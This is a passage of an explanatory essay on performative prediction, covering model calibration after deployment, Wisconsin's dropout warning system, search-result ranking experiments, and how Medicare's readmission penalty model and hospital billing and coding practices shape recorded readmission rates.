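The change in survival shows up in the model's calibration but not in its AUC, because patients with a predicted survival of 40 per cent now survive only 20 per cent of the time. But a model that saved lives would also lose its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every type of patient, either the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, each prediction equals both the old survival rate and the new one, so the two rates must be equal.

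A model that is perfectly calibrated in both periods was therefore useless for choosing treatments. The proof assumes that each type of patient has its own score. If two types share a score, a gain for one could cancel out a loss for the other, and the model would stay calibrated.

Retraining can restore calibration without helping the patients. In the radiotherapy example, the refitted model predicts that 20 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, the centre still withholds treatment from them, and 20 per cent survive. The model is now performatively stable and perfectly calibrated on current patients, and its AUC is still 0.71. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre cannot learn from them that radiotherapy would double those patients' chances of survival.

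### Pneumonia and asthma

A low predicted risk can be just as misleading. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of a pneumonia project, describes a model that learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble and reach care sooner, and hospitals consider them high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. With this faster, more intensive care, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

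The model had correctly learned how asthmatics fare when they receive intensive care. A hospital that used its predictions to send low-risk patients home would have removed the care that made the risk low. Zezulka and Genin (2025) call this a potential self-defeating prophecy in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. They consider it less insidious than a self-fulfilling prediction of high risk, because the unexpected deaths would at least alert the doctors. But when patients or job seekers do as badly as predicted, officials may conclude that nothing could have helped them. In earlier work on Swiss unemployment records, Zezulka and Genin found that workers at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit most.

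Their remedy is to predict what would happen under each available decision. The cancer centre would report that 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without radiotherapy, while 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20 per cent without it. A doctor could then see whom the treatment helps. People who disagree about whom to prioritise could use the same figures, because the figures don't depend on who should have priority. However, the centre cannot get the survival rates without radiotherapy from its original records, because every patient received it.

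### Why ordinary records hide the effect

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why the effect of the prediction itself is even harder to estimate. A model normally calculates its prediction from a person's features, so two people with the same features get the same prediction. The records therefore never show how people with those features would have fared with a different prediction.

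Suppose a lender scores each applicant's debts as *x* and always predicts a default risk of 2*x*, and applicants do default at that rate. The debts might cause all of the defaults, or they might be harmless and the predictions might cause the defaults by raising interest rates. If the true rate is *bx* plus α times the prediction, the lender can infer from its records only that *b* + 2α = 2. Any value of α fits, and more data of the same kind won't narrow the range.

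Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can make it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features it was based on. The developer may have added randomness to the predictions, so that similar people received different ones. The predictions may fall into a few discrete categories, so that they jump at a cut-off while people's circumstances vary smoothly. Or the model may be much more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes, in which case its irregularities provide the necessary variation. In each case somebody must have recorded the predictions when they were made, and ordinary data collection often leaves them out.

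An experiment avoids most of these difficulties. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly selected care providers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other providers' patients.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's school system offers a large test of the second condition. In 2012, its Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. It then labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The department recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, and counsellors use the labels to decide which incoming ninth-graders to prioritise.

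In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders whose later graduation they could check. The risk labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80.

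Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped anyone by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. DEWS puts a margin of about 0.03 either side of each score. A pupil is high-risk if the whole range lies below 0.785, low-risk if it all lies above, and moderate otherwise. A pupil with a score of 0.754 gets a high-risk label and one with 0.756 a moderate one, though the two pupils hardly differ. If the high-risk label triggers useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

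Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Among the 2,746 pupils closest to the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. These figures come only from districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. A separate test of whether the scores helped to predict graduation once all other features were known also could not rule out zero effect.

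The study therefore leaves open whether DEWS did nothing or helped a lot. Five points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the cut-offs, and may not hold for those at greatest risk.

The system's accuracy doesn't show whether it works either. If it helped high-risk pupils graduate, its predictions for them would become less accurate, as with predictions of heart disease. DEWS scores did understate pupils' chances of graduating. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80 per cent, the scores averaged about 0.35 for White pupils and 0.6 for others. A label effect of five points could explain only a small part of the gaps between these scores and the graduation rate. Because White pupils' scores were too low by more, schools working down the list would reach them before equally at-risk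 pupils of other races.

If the effect was small, one likely reason is that a label alone provides no teaching or counseling. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what the schools did in response.

Better predictions might not have helped much. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the features and a simpler one on facts about schools and districts alone. Of the 11 per cent of pupils rated most at risk by each model, 61 per cent graduated on time in the full model's group and 68 per cent in the simpler model's. Both groups had ample room to improve, so help that raised each pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either. This assumes that the help works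 equally well for both groups, and the simpler model does overlook struggling pupils in successful districts. Still, Wisconsin seems to have lacked effective help rather than knowledge about who needed it.

### The order of search results

Online search is at the other extreme, because readers can act on an answer with one click. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced a measure of this influence in *Performative Power* (2022). Take a set *A* of changes a firm could make to its algorithm. For each change *a*, compare every user's data as they are, *z*(*u*), with what they would be under the change, *z*ₐ(*u*), and average the expected distance between the two over all *n* users. Performative power is the largest average that any change in the set can produce:

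*P* = max over *a* in *A* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ₐ(*u*))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under suitable conditions, a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering. A firm with no performative power can only learn the world as it is. In a simple model of competition, performative power is highest for a monopoly, increases when predictions are personalised, and is zero for two firms offering interchangeable services.

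*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a lower bound on this power with a browser extension. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and, at random, left the results unchanged, swapped two of them or, on Google, hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. After data cleaning, 45,625 remained, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

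The first Google result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent, a 44 per cent reduction in its clicks. Swapping it with the third reduced its clicks by 63 per cent. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, advertisements, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

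The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical, although the European Commission's antitrust case against Google reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain. The design also isolates the readers' response, because website owners couldn't see the swaps and so couldn't react to them.

Google's preferred result drew more clicks in first place than its replacements did, so relevance still mattered. But in every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. Clicks alone would largely confirm whichever of these rankings a search engine used.

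A small change in the order of an answer can redirect almost half of the clicks a website gets from that page, while a statewide warning system may not have changed graduation rates. The size of a prediction's effect depends on how many people see it, how easily they can act on it and whether they have anything useful to do, none of which is a property of the model. Accuracy after deployment cannot measure this effect, because it compares a prediction only with the outcome that followed, not with the outcome a different prediction would have produced.

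## How a statistical model sets hospital readmission penalties

In Medicare's readmission programme, a formula turns the output of a statistical model into a cut in hospitals' income. Hospitals cannot ignore that output the way a counsellor can ignore a dropout warning or a reader can scroll past the first search result. The rules are public, so anyone can trace the calculation from the patient records to the payment.

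### Why Medicare counts returns within thirty days

Since 1983, Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, based mainly on the diagnosis (Kim, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*). This gives hospitals a reason to spend less on each stay but little reason to prevent readmissions. If a patient goes home with confusing instructions and returns a week later, the hospital is usually paid again.

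Congress responded by creating the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. Its premise was that high readmission rates indicate poor care, especially poor arrangements for discharge, according to *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* (Banerjee, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2021). Hospitals have some control over these rates. *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, a briefing from the health policy organisation KFF, lists measures that studies support, including clearer discharge instructions, coordination with patients' own doctors and fewer complications during the first stay.

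*National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* (Suter, Li and colleagues, 2014) found that rates also varied widely between hospitals. Adjusted readmission rates for heart failure ranged from 17.1 to 30.7 per cent in the three years to June 2012. The paper calculated that if every hospital above the median had lowered its rate to the median, patients treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia would have had about 31,400 fewer unplanned readmissions. That is only about 5 per cent of the total for those conditions, so most readmissions would still have happened.

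The penalties began in October 2012 with the same three conditions. Medicare added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and planned hip and knee replacements in fiscal year 2015, and coronary bypass surgery in fiscal year 2017. (A federal fiscal year starts the previous October.) The maximum penalty was 1 per cent of a hospital's base payments in the first year and 2 per cent in the second, and has been 3 per cent since fiscal year 2015.

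### From patient records to a ratio

Under the programme, a readmission is an unplanned return to any acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge. The reason for the return doesn't matter, according to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, so a heart failure patient who comes back with a broken hip counts. Returns for scheduled chemotherapy or outpatient observation are excluded.

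Comparing raw rates would punish hospitals with sicker patients, so CMS adjusts for age, sex and other illnesses, which it takes from the bills that hospitals and doctors submit. Suter and colleagues describe the method, a hierarchical logistic regression. For each condition, it estimates a patient's chance of readmission, *p*, from an equation of this form:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

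The *x*'s describe the patient, and the *b*'s, which are the same for every hospital, measure how much each characteristic matters. Each hospital has its own intercept *a*, which is higher if its patients return more often than expected for their age and illnesses.

CMS then adds up the chances of readmission for all of a hospital's patients twice. The sum using the hospital's own intercept is its predicted readmissions, and the sum using the average intercept is its expected readmissions. The excess readmission ratio is predicted readmissions divided by expected readmissions. The word "predicted" is misleading, because those patients have already gone home and either returned or not. It refers to the model's estimate of the hospital's underlying rate, which usually differs from the rate in the records.

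The difference comes from the "hierarchical" part of the model. Many hospitals treat few patients with a given condition. In the data that Suter and colleagues used, the median hospital had only 30 heart attack discharges in three years. At the national readmission rate of 18.3 per cent, we would expect five or six of those patients to return. About one in six average hospitals of that size would have eight or more return by luck alone, a rate of at least 27 per cent.

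The model allows for this by treating hospitals as members of one population whose intercepts vary around a common average. It uses all the data to estimate how widely they vary. Each hospital's estimate falls between its own record and the average, and the fewer patients the hospital has, the closer its estimate is to the average.

A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a hospital with *n* patients gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 300) on its own record, with the rest on the average. The 300 is invented; the real pull depends on how much hospitals differ and how much luck affects their rates. Three hospitals each readmit 24 per cent of their heart failure patients, when an average hospital would readmit 20 per cent of the same patients:

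| Patients | Actual rate | Predicted rate | Expected rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 21% | 20% | 1.05 |
| 300 | 24% | 22% | 20% | 1.10 |
| 900 | 24% | 23% | 20% | 1.15 |

This protects small hospitals from fines for bad luck, but it also shields those that really are worse than average. It gives small hospitals less credit for improvement, too. If the smallest hospital in the table cut its actual rate by one percentage point, its predicted rate would fall by only a quarter of a point.

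### From the ratio to a payment cut

Until fiscal 2019, CMS compared every hospital with the national average. Hospitals with many poor patients objected, because poverty makes readmission more likely and the model does not adjust for it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 therefore required CMS to compare hospitals that serve similar shares of poor patients. CMS now sorts hospitals into five peer groups by their share of patients who also have full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and compares each hospital's ratio with the median in its group.

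The regulation in force, which eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* reproduces, then defines the cut. With the terms rearranged, it is:

cut = *M* × Σ *s* × (ratio − peer median), up to a maximum of 3 per cent

The sum includes only the conditions on which the hospital's ratio is above its peer median, so a good result for pneumonia can't offset a bad one for heart failure. The share *s* is the part of the hospital's base payments that comes from the condition. *M*, the neutrality modifier, is a single national number that keeps Medicare's total savings the same as under the old comparison.

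The middle hospital in the table has 22 predicted and 20 expected readmissions per 100 patients. Suppose that its peer median is 1.00, heart failure brings in 8 per cent of its base payments, *M* is 0.95, and it does no worse than its peers on the other conditions.

1. Its ratio is 22/20 = 1.10.
2. Its excess over the peer median is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.
3. Its cut is 0.95 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.0076, or 0.76 per cent.
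4. CMS multiplies each of its base payments by 0.9924 for a year. If those payments would have come to $50 million, the hospital loses $380,000.

The same hospital would lose 0.46 per cent in a peer group with a median of 1.04, and nothing in one with a median of 1.10.

The cut applies to base payments for every Medicare inpatient, including those admitted for conditions the penalty does not count. According to MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, it does not apply to some additional payments, such as those for teaching and for treating many poor patients. Hospitals that depend more on Medicare lose a larger share of their total income. Banerjee and colleagues call this an unintended burden, although they found no sign that these hospitals reduced readmissions more than others did.

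The penalty is also much larger than the payments for the excess readmissions. The hospital in the example had two more readmissions than expected per 100 patients, but it loses the payment for 9.5 admissions per 100 patients because the formula multiplies its excess of 0.10 by its payments for *all* heart failure admissions. For a condition with only 5 expected readmissions per 100 patients, the same ratio would lead to the same penalty for half an excess readmission.

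This changes the value of each readmission to the hospital. If the hospital prevents one, it loses one payment. But its actual readmission rate falls by one patient in 300, its predicted rate falls by half as much, and it avoids penalties worth about 2.4 payments over the years that the discharge stays in the data, assuming readmissions are paid at the heart failure rate. It saves the same amount if the patient does come back but the hospital bills the visit as an observation stay. A hospital already below its peer median on every condition saves nothing either way, since the programme has no bonuses.

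### How many hospitals pay

Medicare is penalising 2,334 hospitals, or 80 per cent, in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Pifer Parduhn's *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (2026). The year before, it penalised 2,304, or 78 per cent. Most of the cuts are small. CMS estimated that the penalties would take 0.48 per cent of the affected hospitals' payments, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the new payment rule by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers.

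The most recent available total in dollars is for fiscal 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS penalizes 2,273 hospitals for high readmissions* put it at $320 million, with an average cut of 0.43 per cent. For fiscal 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that 70.1 per cent of hospitals would lose less than 1 per cent, which leaves about 8 per cent losing more. The average cut was 0.33 per cent in the peer group with the most Medicaid patients and 0.35 per cent in the group with the fewest. These figures show that the peer groups have evened out the penalties, but not that care is equally good in both, because each group has its own median.

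The formula would fine a large share of hospitals in almost any circumstances, so the fact that it fines four in five is weak evidence of widespread bad care. About half the hospitals in a peer group are above the median for any given condition. If results for the six conditions were unrelated, a hospital scored on all of them would have only a 1 in 64 chance of being above the median for none and so avoiding a fine. In practice, more hospitals avoid one because the results are related and many hospitals treat too few patients to be scored on every condition.

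The penalties would not disappear if every hospital improved, because CMS refits the model each year to more recent discharges. If all hospitals cut their readmissions by a tenth, the predicted and expected numbers would both fall, and the ratios would stay about the same. A hospital can lower its ratio only by improving faster than its peers.

The small rise in 2027 is hard to interpret because the data changed. In its fiscal 2026 rule, CMS decided that from 2027 it would use two years of discharges instead of three and would count patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members. It dropped a proposal to include payments for these patients in the calculation, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *Current Report Articles*. Hospitals are now graded on both kinds of patient, but the penalty cuts only CMS's direct payments for traditional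 Medicare patients. The 2026 rule also ended the special exclusions for COVID-19 (Franco, 2025, *CMS Issues Final Rule for FY 2026 Inpatient and Long-Term Care Hospital*).

The fiscal 2027 rule adds a seventh condition, sepsis. Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), hospitals will receive confidential estimates of their sepsis penalties for two years, and the measure will affect payments from fiscal 2030. Hospitals will thus have several years to respond to the estimates before sepsis penalties apply. HFMA reports that CMS expects the measure to save up to $170 million.

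### How far the model resembles an oracle

The regression is an answer-only system. It takes in records and returns a ratio, and it can't move money or contact a hospital. CMS fits it to past readmissions without regard to the effect of publishing the results, so the fitting doesn't favour ratios that would influence hospitals. If hospitals change their behaviour in unwelcome ways, the cause isn't a model trying to manipulate them.

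The readmission model is a poor stand-in for an oracle in other respects, because it is an ordinary statistical model with a published method and is far simpler than the AI systems in the safety debate. A hospital's finance department can work out which changes would lower the hospital's ratio, whereas a more capable and less transparent predictor might be harder to game.

The model also uses data on past care. The discharges behind the fiscal 2026 penalties went back to July 2021, so some of the payment cuts that began in October 2025 were for care given more than four years earlier. A ratio published today can't change whether a patient came back in 2021. It influences hospitals because they know there will be another ratio next year and how CMS will calculate it. Hospitals are therefore more like the loan applicants in strategic classification than like depositors in a bank run.

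The largest difference from Karnofsky's tool is the financial penalty, which legislators attached to the model's output and the model doesn't take into account. Karnofsky's tool leaves the decision to its user, but no official at CMS reviews a hospital's ratio to decide whether a fine is sensible. Hospitals get 30 days to check the calculation, but they can't correct the underlying bills during that time, and the law bars courts from reviewing the method. The model only produces an answer, but the regulation applies that answer to hospitals every year without anyone choosing to follow it.

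CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia in 2009, using the same kind of model, but did not base penalties on them until October 2012. Comparing the two periods should in principle separate the effect of the penalties from that of publishing the rates. In practice the comparison is less clear, because the penalty law passed in March 2010 and hospitals had two and a half years to prepare.

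## Observation stays, diagnosis coding and the fall in readmissions

In *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Zuckerman (2016) and four co-authors followed 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. After adjustment for age and illness, the recorded share of patients readmitted within 30 days of treatment for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia fell from 21.5 to 17.8 per cent. For conditions that carried no penalty, it fell from 15.3 to 13.1 per cent. Both rates fell fastest in the two and a half years between the passing of the law in 2010 and the first penalties in 2012, then almost levelled off.

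Both the count of readmissions and the adjustment for illness come from bills. Billing practices changed while the rates were falling, which may account for part of the recorded improvement.

### One bed, two kinds of bill

A doctor who keeps a patient in hospital signs an order that makes the patient either an inpatient or an outpatient under observation. Hospitals once kept nearly all observation patients in special units. Now these patients are often on ordinary wards, or sometimes in intensive care, and their treatment can be indistinguishable from an inpatient's, according to *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* (2021). CMS advises hospitals to admit patients as inpatients if they are likely to need at least two midnights of care, but many observation stays last longer than that.

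Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) point out in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* that billing a stay as observation can cut the hospital's payment by more than 75 per cent. The patient may owe a fifth of the bill. Nights under observation also don't count towards the three inpatient nights that Medicare requires before it pays for a skilled nursing facility.

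Suppose a woman goes home after treatment for heart failure and comes back twelve days later, short of breath. She spends a night on a ward, receives drugs to clear the fluid from her lungs, and leaves. The penalty model counts her return as a readmission if the hospital bills the night as an inpatient stay, but not if it bills it as observation. It also doesn't count her return if her *first* stay was under observation, because the count starts only from inpatient discharges.

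In 2014, these two exclusions left out 18 per cent of returns among patients treated for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Among the pairs of stays that involved observation, 53 per cent were an admission followed by observation, 34 per cent were observation followed by an admission, and 13 per cent were observation both times. These figures cover a single year, so they don't show how much the missing returns contributed to the fall in readmissions.

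### The fall with observation stays included

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, used data on 8.9 million hospital stays to estimate that contribution. They calculated the 30-day readmission rate the official way, which counts only admissions, and then again with observation stays included both as first stays and as returns.

| | January 2009 to March 2010 | October 2012 to December 2015 | Change in points |
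|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised conditions, admissions only | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.49 |
| Other conditions, admissions only | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Penalised conditions, with observation | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Other conditions, with observation | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |

For the penalised conditions, 0.66 points of the original 1.49-point fall remain, or 44 per cent. The official rate therefore fell by more than returns to a hospital bed did.

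The comparison doesn't show why hospitals used observation more. The result would be the same whether they were avoiding penalties, complying with auditors or treating people faster. It also doesn't show that the programme caused the remaining 0.66 points of the fall, since the rate for other conditions fell by slightly more. In a separate comparison, Sabbatini and colleagues found that rates for the penalised conditions fell about half a point further at hospitals exempt from the programme. Some of the 0.83 points that disappeared may have been a real gain for patients. If one night under observation replaced a week as an inpatient, most people would call that an improvement, but this method counts each as one return.

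Comparing penalised conditions with other conditions gives more direct evidence about the penalties. On the official count, the penalised conditions improved by about 0.35 points more than the others, equivalent to roughly 40,000 fewer hospitalisations a year. With observation stays included, they improved by 0.10 points less than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Patients who returned for observation account for little of that reversal. When Sabbatini and colleagues counted those returns but still tracked only patients discharged from inpatient stays, the penalised conditions kept an advantage of 0.31 points. The advantage disappeared only when they also tracked patients whose first stay was under observation. Such stays had grown from 14 to 21 per cent of the total for the other conditions, but only from 2 to 4 per cent for the penalised ones.

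A likely explanation is that hospitals moved their milder cases to observation. If a hospital has 100 inpatients, of whom 80 have a 20 per cent chance of returning and 20 have a 10 per cent chance, its overall readmission rate is 18 per cent. If it starts billing the 20 milder cases as observation, its inpatient rate rises to 20 per cent, although nobody's care has changed. A shift like this would have kept the official rate for the other conditions higher and made the penalised ones look better by comparison. A rate that counts both inpatients and observation patients would stay at 18 per cent.

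The programme could still have worked. If hospitals responded to the penalties by improving discharge for all their patients, readmissions for the other conditions would have fallen too, and the comparison would not show the effect. Sabbatini and colleagues doubt this, because readmissions also fell among patients with other insurers, at exempt hospitals and in Canada, which had no such programme. They think a general trend in medical care is a more plausible explanation.

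### Did hospitals relabel patients to avoid penalties?

Zuckerman's team checked whether hospitals were substituting observation stays for readmissions and found no sign of it. The share of patients who had an observation stay within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6 to 4.7 per cent for the penalised conditions, but it had already been rising before the law passed, and it rose almost as much for the other conditions. If hospitals had been substituting, those with the largest increases in observation stays should have had the largest falls in readmissions. Across 2,936 hospitals, the two changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

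In *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter to the journal, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) objected that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points while observation stays rose by 2.1. That rise offsets 57 per cent of the fall, almost the same share that Sabbatini and colleagues later removed. The two sides are therefore closer on the size of the shift than their conclusions suggest, but they differ over whether the penalties caused it.

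The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zuckerman's team calculated rates monthly, and the average hospital discharged only about 25 patients a month with the penalised conditions. With so few patients, chance alone typically moves a hospital's monthly readmission rate by about eight percentage points. That much noise pulls a correlation towards zero even if some hospitals are substituting observation stays for readmissions.

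A sharper test uses the thirty-day limit. Patients who return on day 30 are much like those who return on day 31, but only a return by day 30 can add to a penalty. A hospital that uses observation to avoid penalties should therefore use it more just before the limit than just after. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program On Readmission*, a 2018 paper in *Health Affairs*, applied this method, regression discontinuity, to heart failure, as the Wisconsin study did to dropouts. It found no overall effect on the use of observation, but at hospitals that had not been penalised, use was 5.4 per cent higher just before the limit.

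The effect appeared at non-penalised hospitals, although penalised hospitals had more to gain. The non-penalised hospitals may have escaped a penalty partly because they used observation this way. The result could also be due to chance, since dividing hospitals into groups gives a random difference more opportunities to appear. Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, had earlier found that observation stays at non-penalised hospitals lasted about an hour longer just before the limit, but that result did not hold up in other versions of their statistical model. Some hospitals may well have taken the limit into account when using observation stays, but the evidence is weak.

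The thirty-day test can also miss a hospital that puts every short-stay patient under observation, whatever the day, because its recorded readmissions will fall with no jump at day thirty. Wright and colleagues, a team that includes Sabbatini, looked for this by measuring observation stays as a share of all hospital stays. Between the period before the law and the first two years of penalties, that share rose from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent for the penalised conditions and from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent for a comparison group. Once penalties began, the share grew faster for the penalised conditions, by 0.02 percentage points a month. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and Wright and colleagues concluded that the penalties were not a major cause of the growth.

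They suspect that auditors, rather than the penalties, drove the growth in observation stays. From 2009, Medicare's contractors reviewed bills nationwide and reclaimed money from hospitals for short admissions that, in their view, should have been observation stays. The audits identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, while readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022. Auditors didn't limit themselves to three conditions, which fits the widespread growth in observation stays. *Trends in Preventable Hospitalization Rates for Children* reports a similar pattern among patients the penalties don't cover. In Wisconsin, observation grew from 13.2 per cent of children's stays in 2012 to 42.6 per cent in 2019. Across the six states in the study, apparent falls in hospitalisation shrank or reversed when the count included observation stays.

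Wright and colleagues add that a hospital would lose far more in payments by relabelling patients than it would save on penalties, which averaged $217,000 in 2018. That is true of a hospital that relabels patients wholesale, but one above its peer median could still profit by relabelling selected returns, since each one saved about 2.4 payments in the earlier worked example. Stronger evidence against widespread gaming is that observation stays grew nearly as much where there was no penalty to avoid.

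### More diagnoses, lower ratios

Diagnosis coding is closer to strategic classification than observation billing is, because it changes only the patient's recorded features, while observation billing changes the recorded outcome. When a patient's bills list more illnesses, the expected chance of readmission rises, and the hospital's ratio falls for the same number of returns.

Suppose the hospital in the worked example lists more diagnoses on its bills, which raises its expected rate from 20 to 21 per cent while its actual rate stays at 24 per cent. The predicted rate, halfway between the two, becomes 22.5 per cent, and the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.07. The hospital's annual penalty drops from $380,000 to about $271,000, although its patients and the number who return are unchanged.

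If every hospital adds diagnoses, CMS's yearly refitting removes most of this advantage, because each recorded illness then indicates less risk. Researchers who apply one set of weights to many years of data don't get this correction. Suppose 20 per cent of patients return in each of two years, but their recorded illnesses imply a rate of 20 per cent in the first year and 21 per cent in the second. The adjusted rate will seem to fall to about 19 per cent.

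Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) examined 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, they attributed 63 per cent of the reported fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 per cent at hospitals subject to the programme and by 20 per cent at control hospitals. The team could not tell whether the hospitals were gaming the adjustment, had previously recorded too few diagnoses, or were treating sicker patients.

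A year later, Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane cause in a new version of Medicare's electronic claim form, which raised the limit on diagnoses from nine or ten to 25. In November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, when CMS began encouraging hospitals to use the new form, 70 per cent listed eleven or more.

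Ody and colleagues then recalculated the trend using only the first nine diagnoses on each bill. Between the law's passage and the first penalties, the yearly decline in readmissions had seemed to speed up by 1.04 percentage points. With the shorter lists, the speed-up was 0.54 points, which is 48 per cent smaller. They doubted that gaming played much part, because the official adjustment relies mainly on bills from the year before the stay, so adding diagnoses to the bill for the stay itself would achieve little.

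Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, confirmed the abrupt change. In January 2011, the number of recorded conditions jumped by 17.7 per cent for the penalised diagnoses and 17.9 per cent for the others, as we would expect from a new form. The extra codes also made readmission slightly easier to predict, so at least some of them described real illness. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, recorded conditions rose for the penalised diagnoses and dipped slightly for the rest, which is harder to attribute to the form. This difference could reflect selective coding but doesn't prove it.

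Researchers disagree about the size of the coding effect. Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019) argued in *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment* that earlier researchers had used too few kinds of bill. CMS also draws on bills from outpatient clinics and individual doctors, so a diagnosis that didn't fit on the hospital's form would often appear elsewhere. Using all these sources, they found that the longer form added less than 1 per cent to the number of recorded risk factors and did not significantly raise the measured risk of readmission, although the measured risk did rise when they used hospital bills alone.

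The team included developers of the official measures, who knew the data well but also had a stake in the answer. Their result makes it doubtful that the new form distorted CMS's own ratios by anything like 48 per cent. It does less to rule out such a distortion in studies that relied on hospital bills.

Ody and colleagues also corrected for differences in starting readmission rates, a correction that doesn't depend on coding. Rates started higher for the penalised conditions, so the same proportional improvement produces a larger fall in percentage points. Cutting a rate by a tenth lowers it by 2.2 points if it starts at 22 per cent, but by only 1.5 if it starts at 15 per cent. When they compared proportional changes, the penalised conditions at penalised hospitals improved no more than either control group. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout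 the system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

Adding these percentages together would be a mistake. The 63 and 48 per cent are rival estimates of the coding effect, measured in different ways. Sabbatini and colleagues used only the first nine diagnoses throughout, so the 56 per cent they removed is on top of a coding correction. Their work and Ody's both still find a modest fall in readmissions, but it is no greater where the penalties applied. These comparisons cannot show whether the programme improved care for everyone or the fall would have happened anyway, and the question remains open.

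### Counting every return

One remedy is to count the time patients spend back in hospital care, however the hospital bills it. CMS has developed such a measure, excess days in acute care, for public reporting rather than for the readmission penalty. It adds up the days of each unplanned readmission, observation time in half-days, and half a day for each emergency visit that ends with the patient going home. It then compares the total with the number expected for similar patients. A hospital gains nothing on this measure by rebilling a two-day readmission as two days of observation. It can still improve its result by shortening return stays, which may or may not be good for patients.

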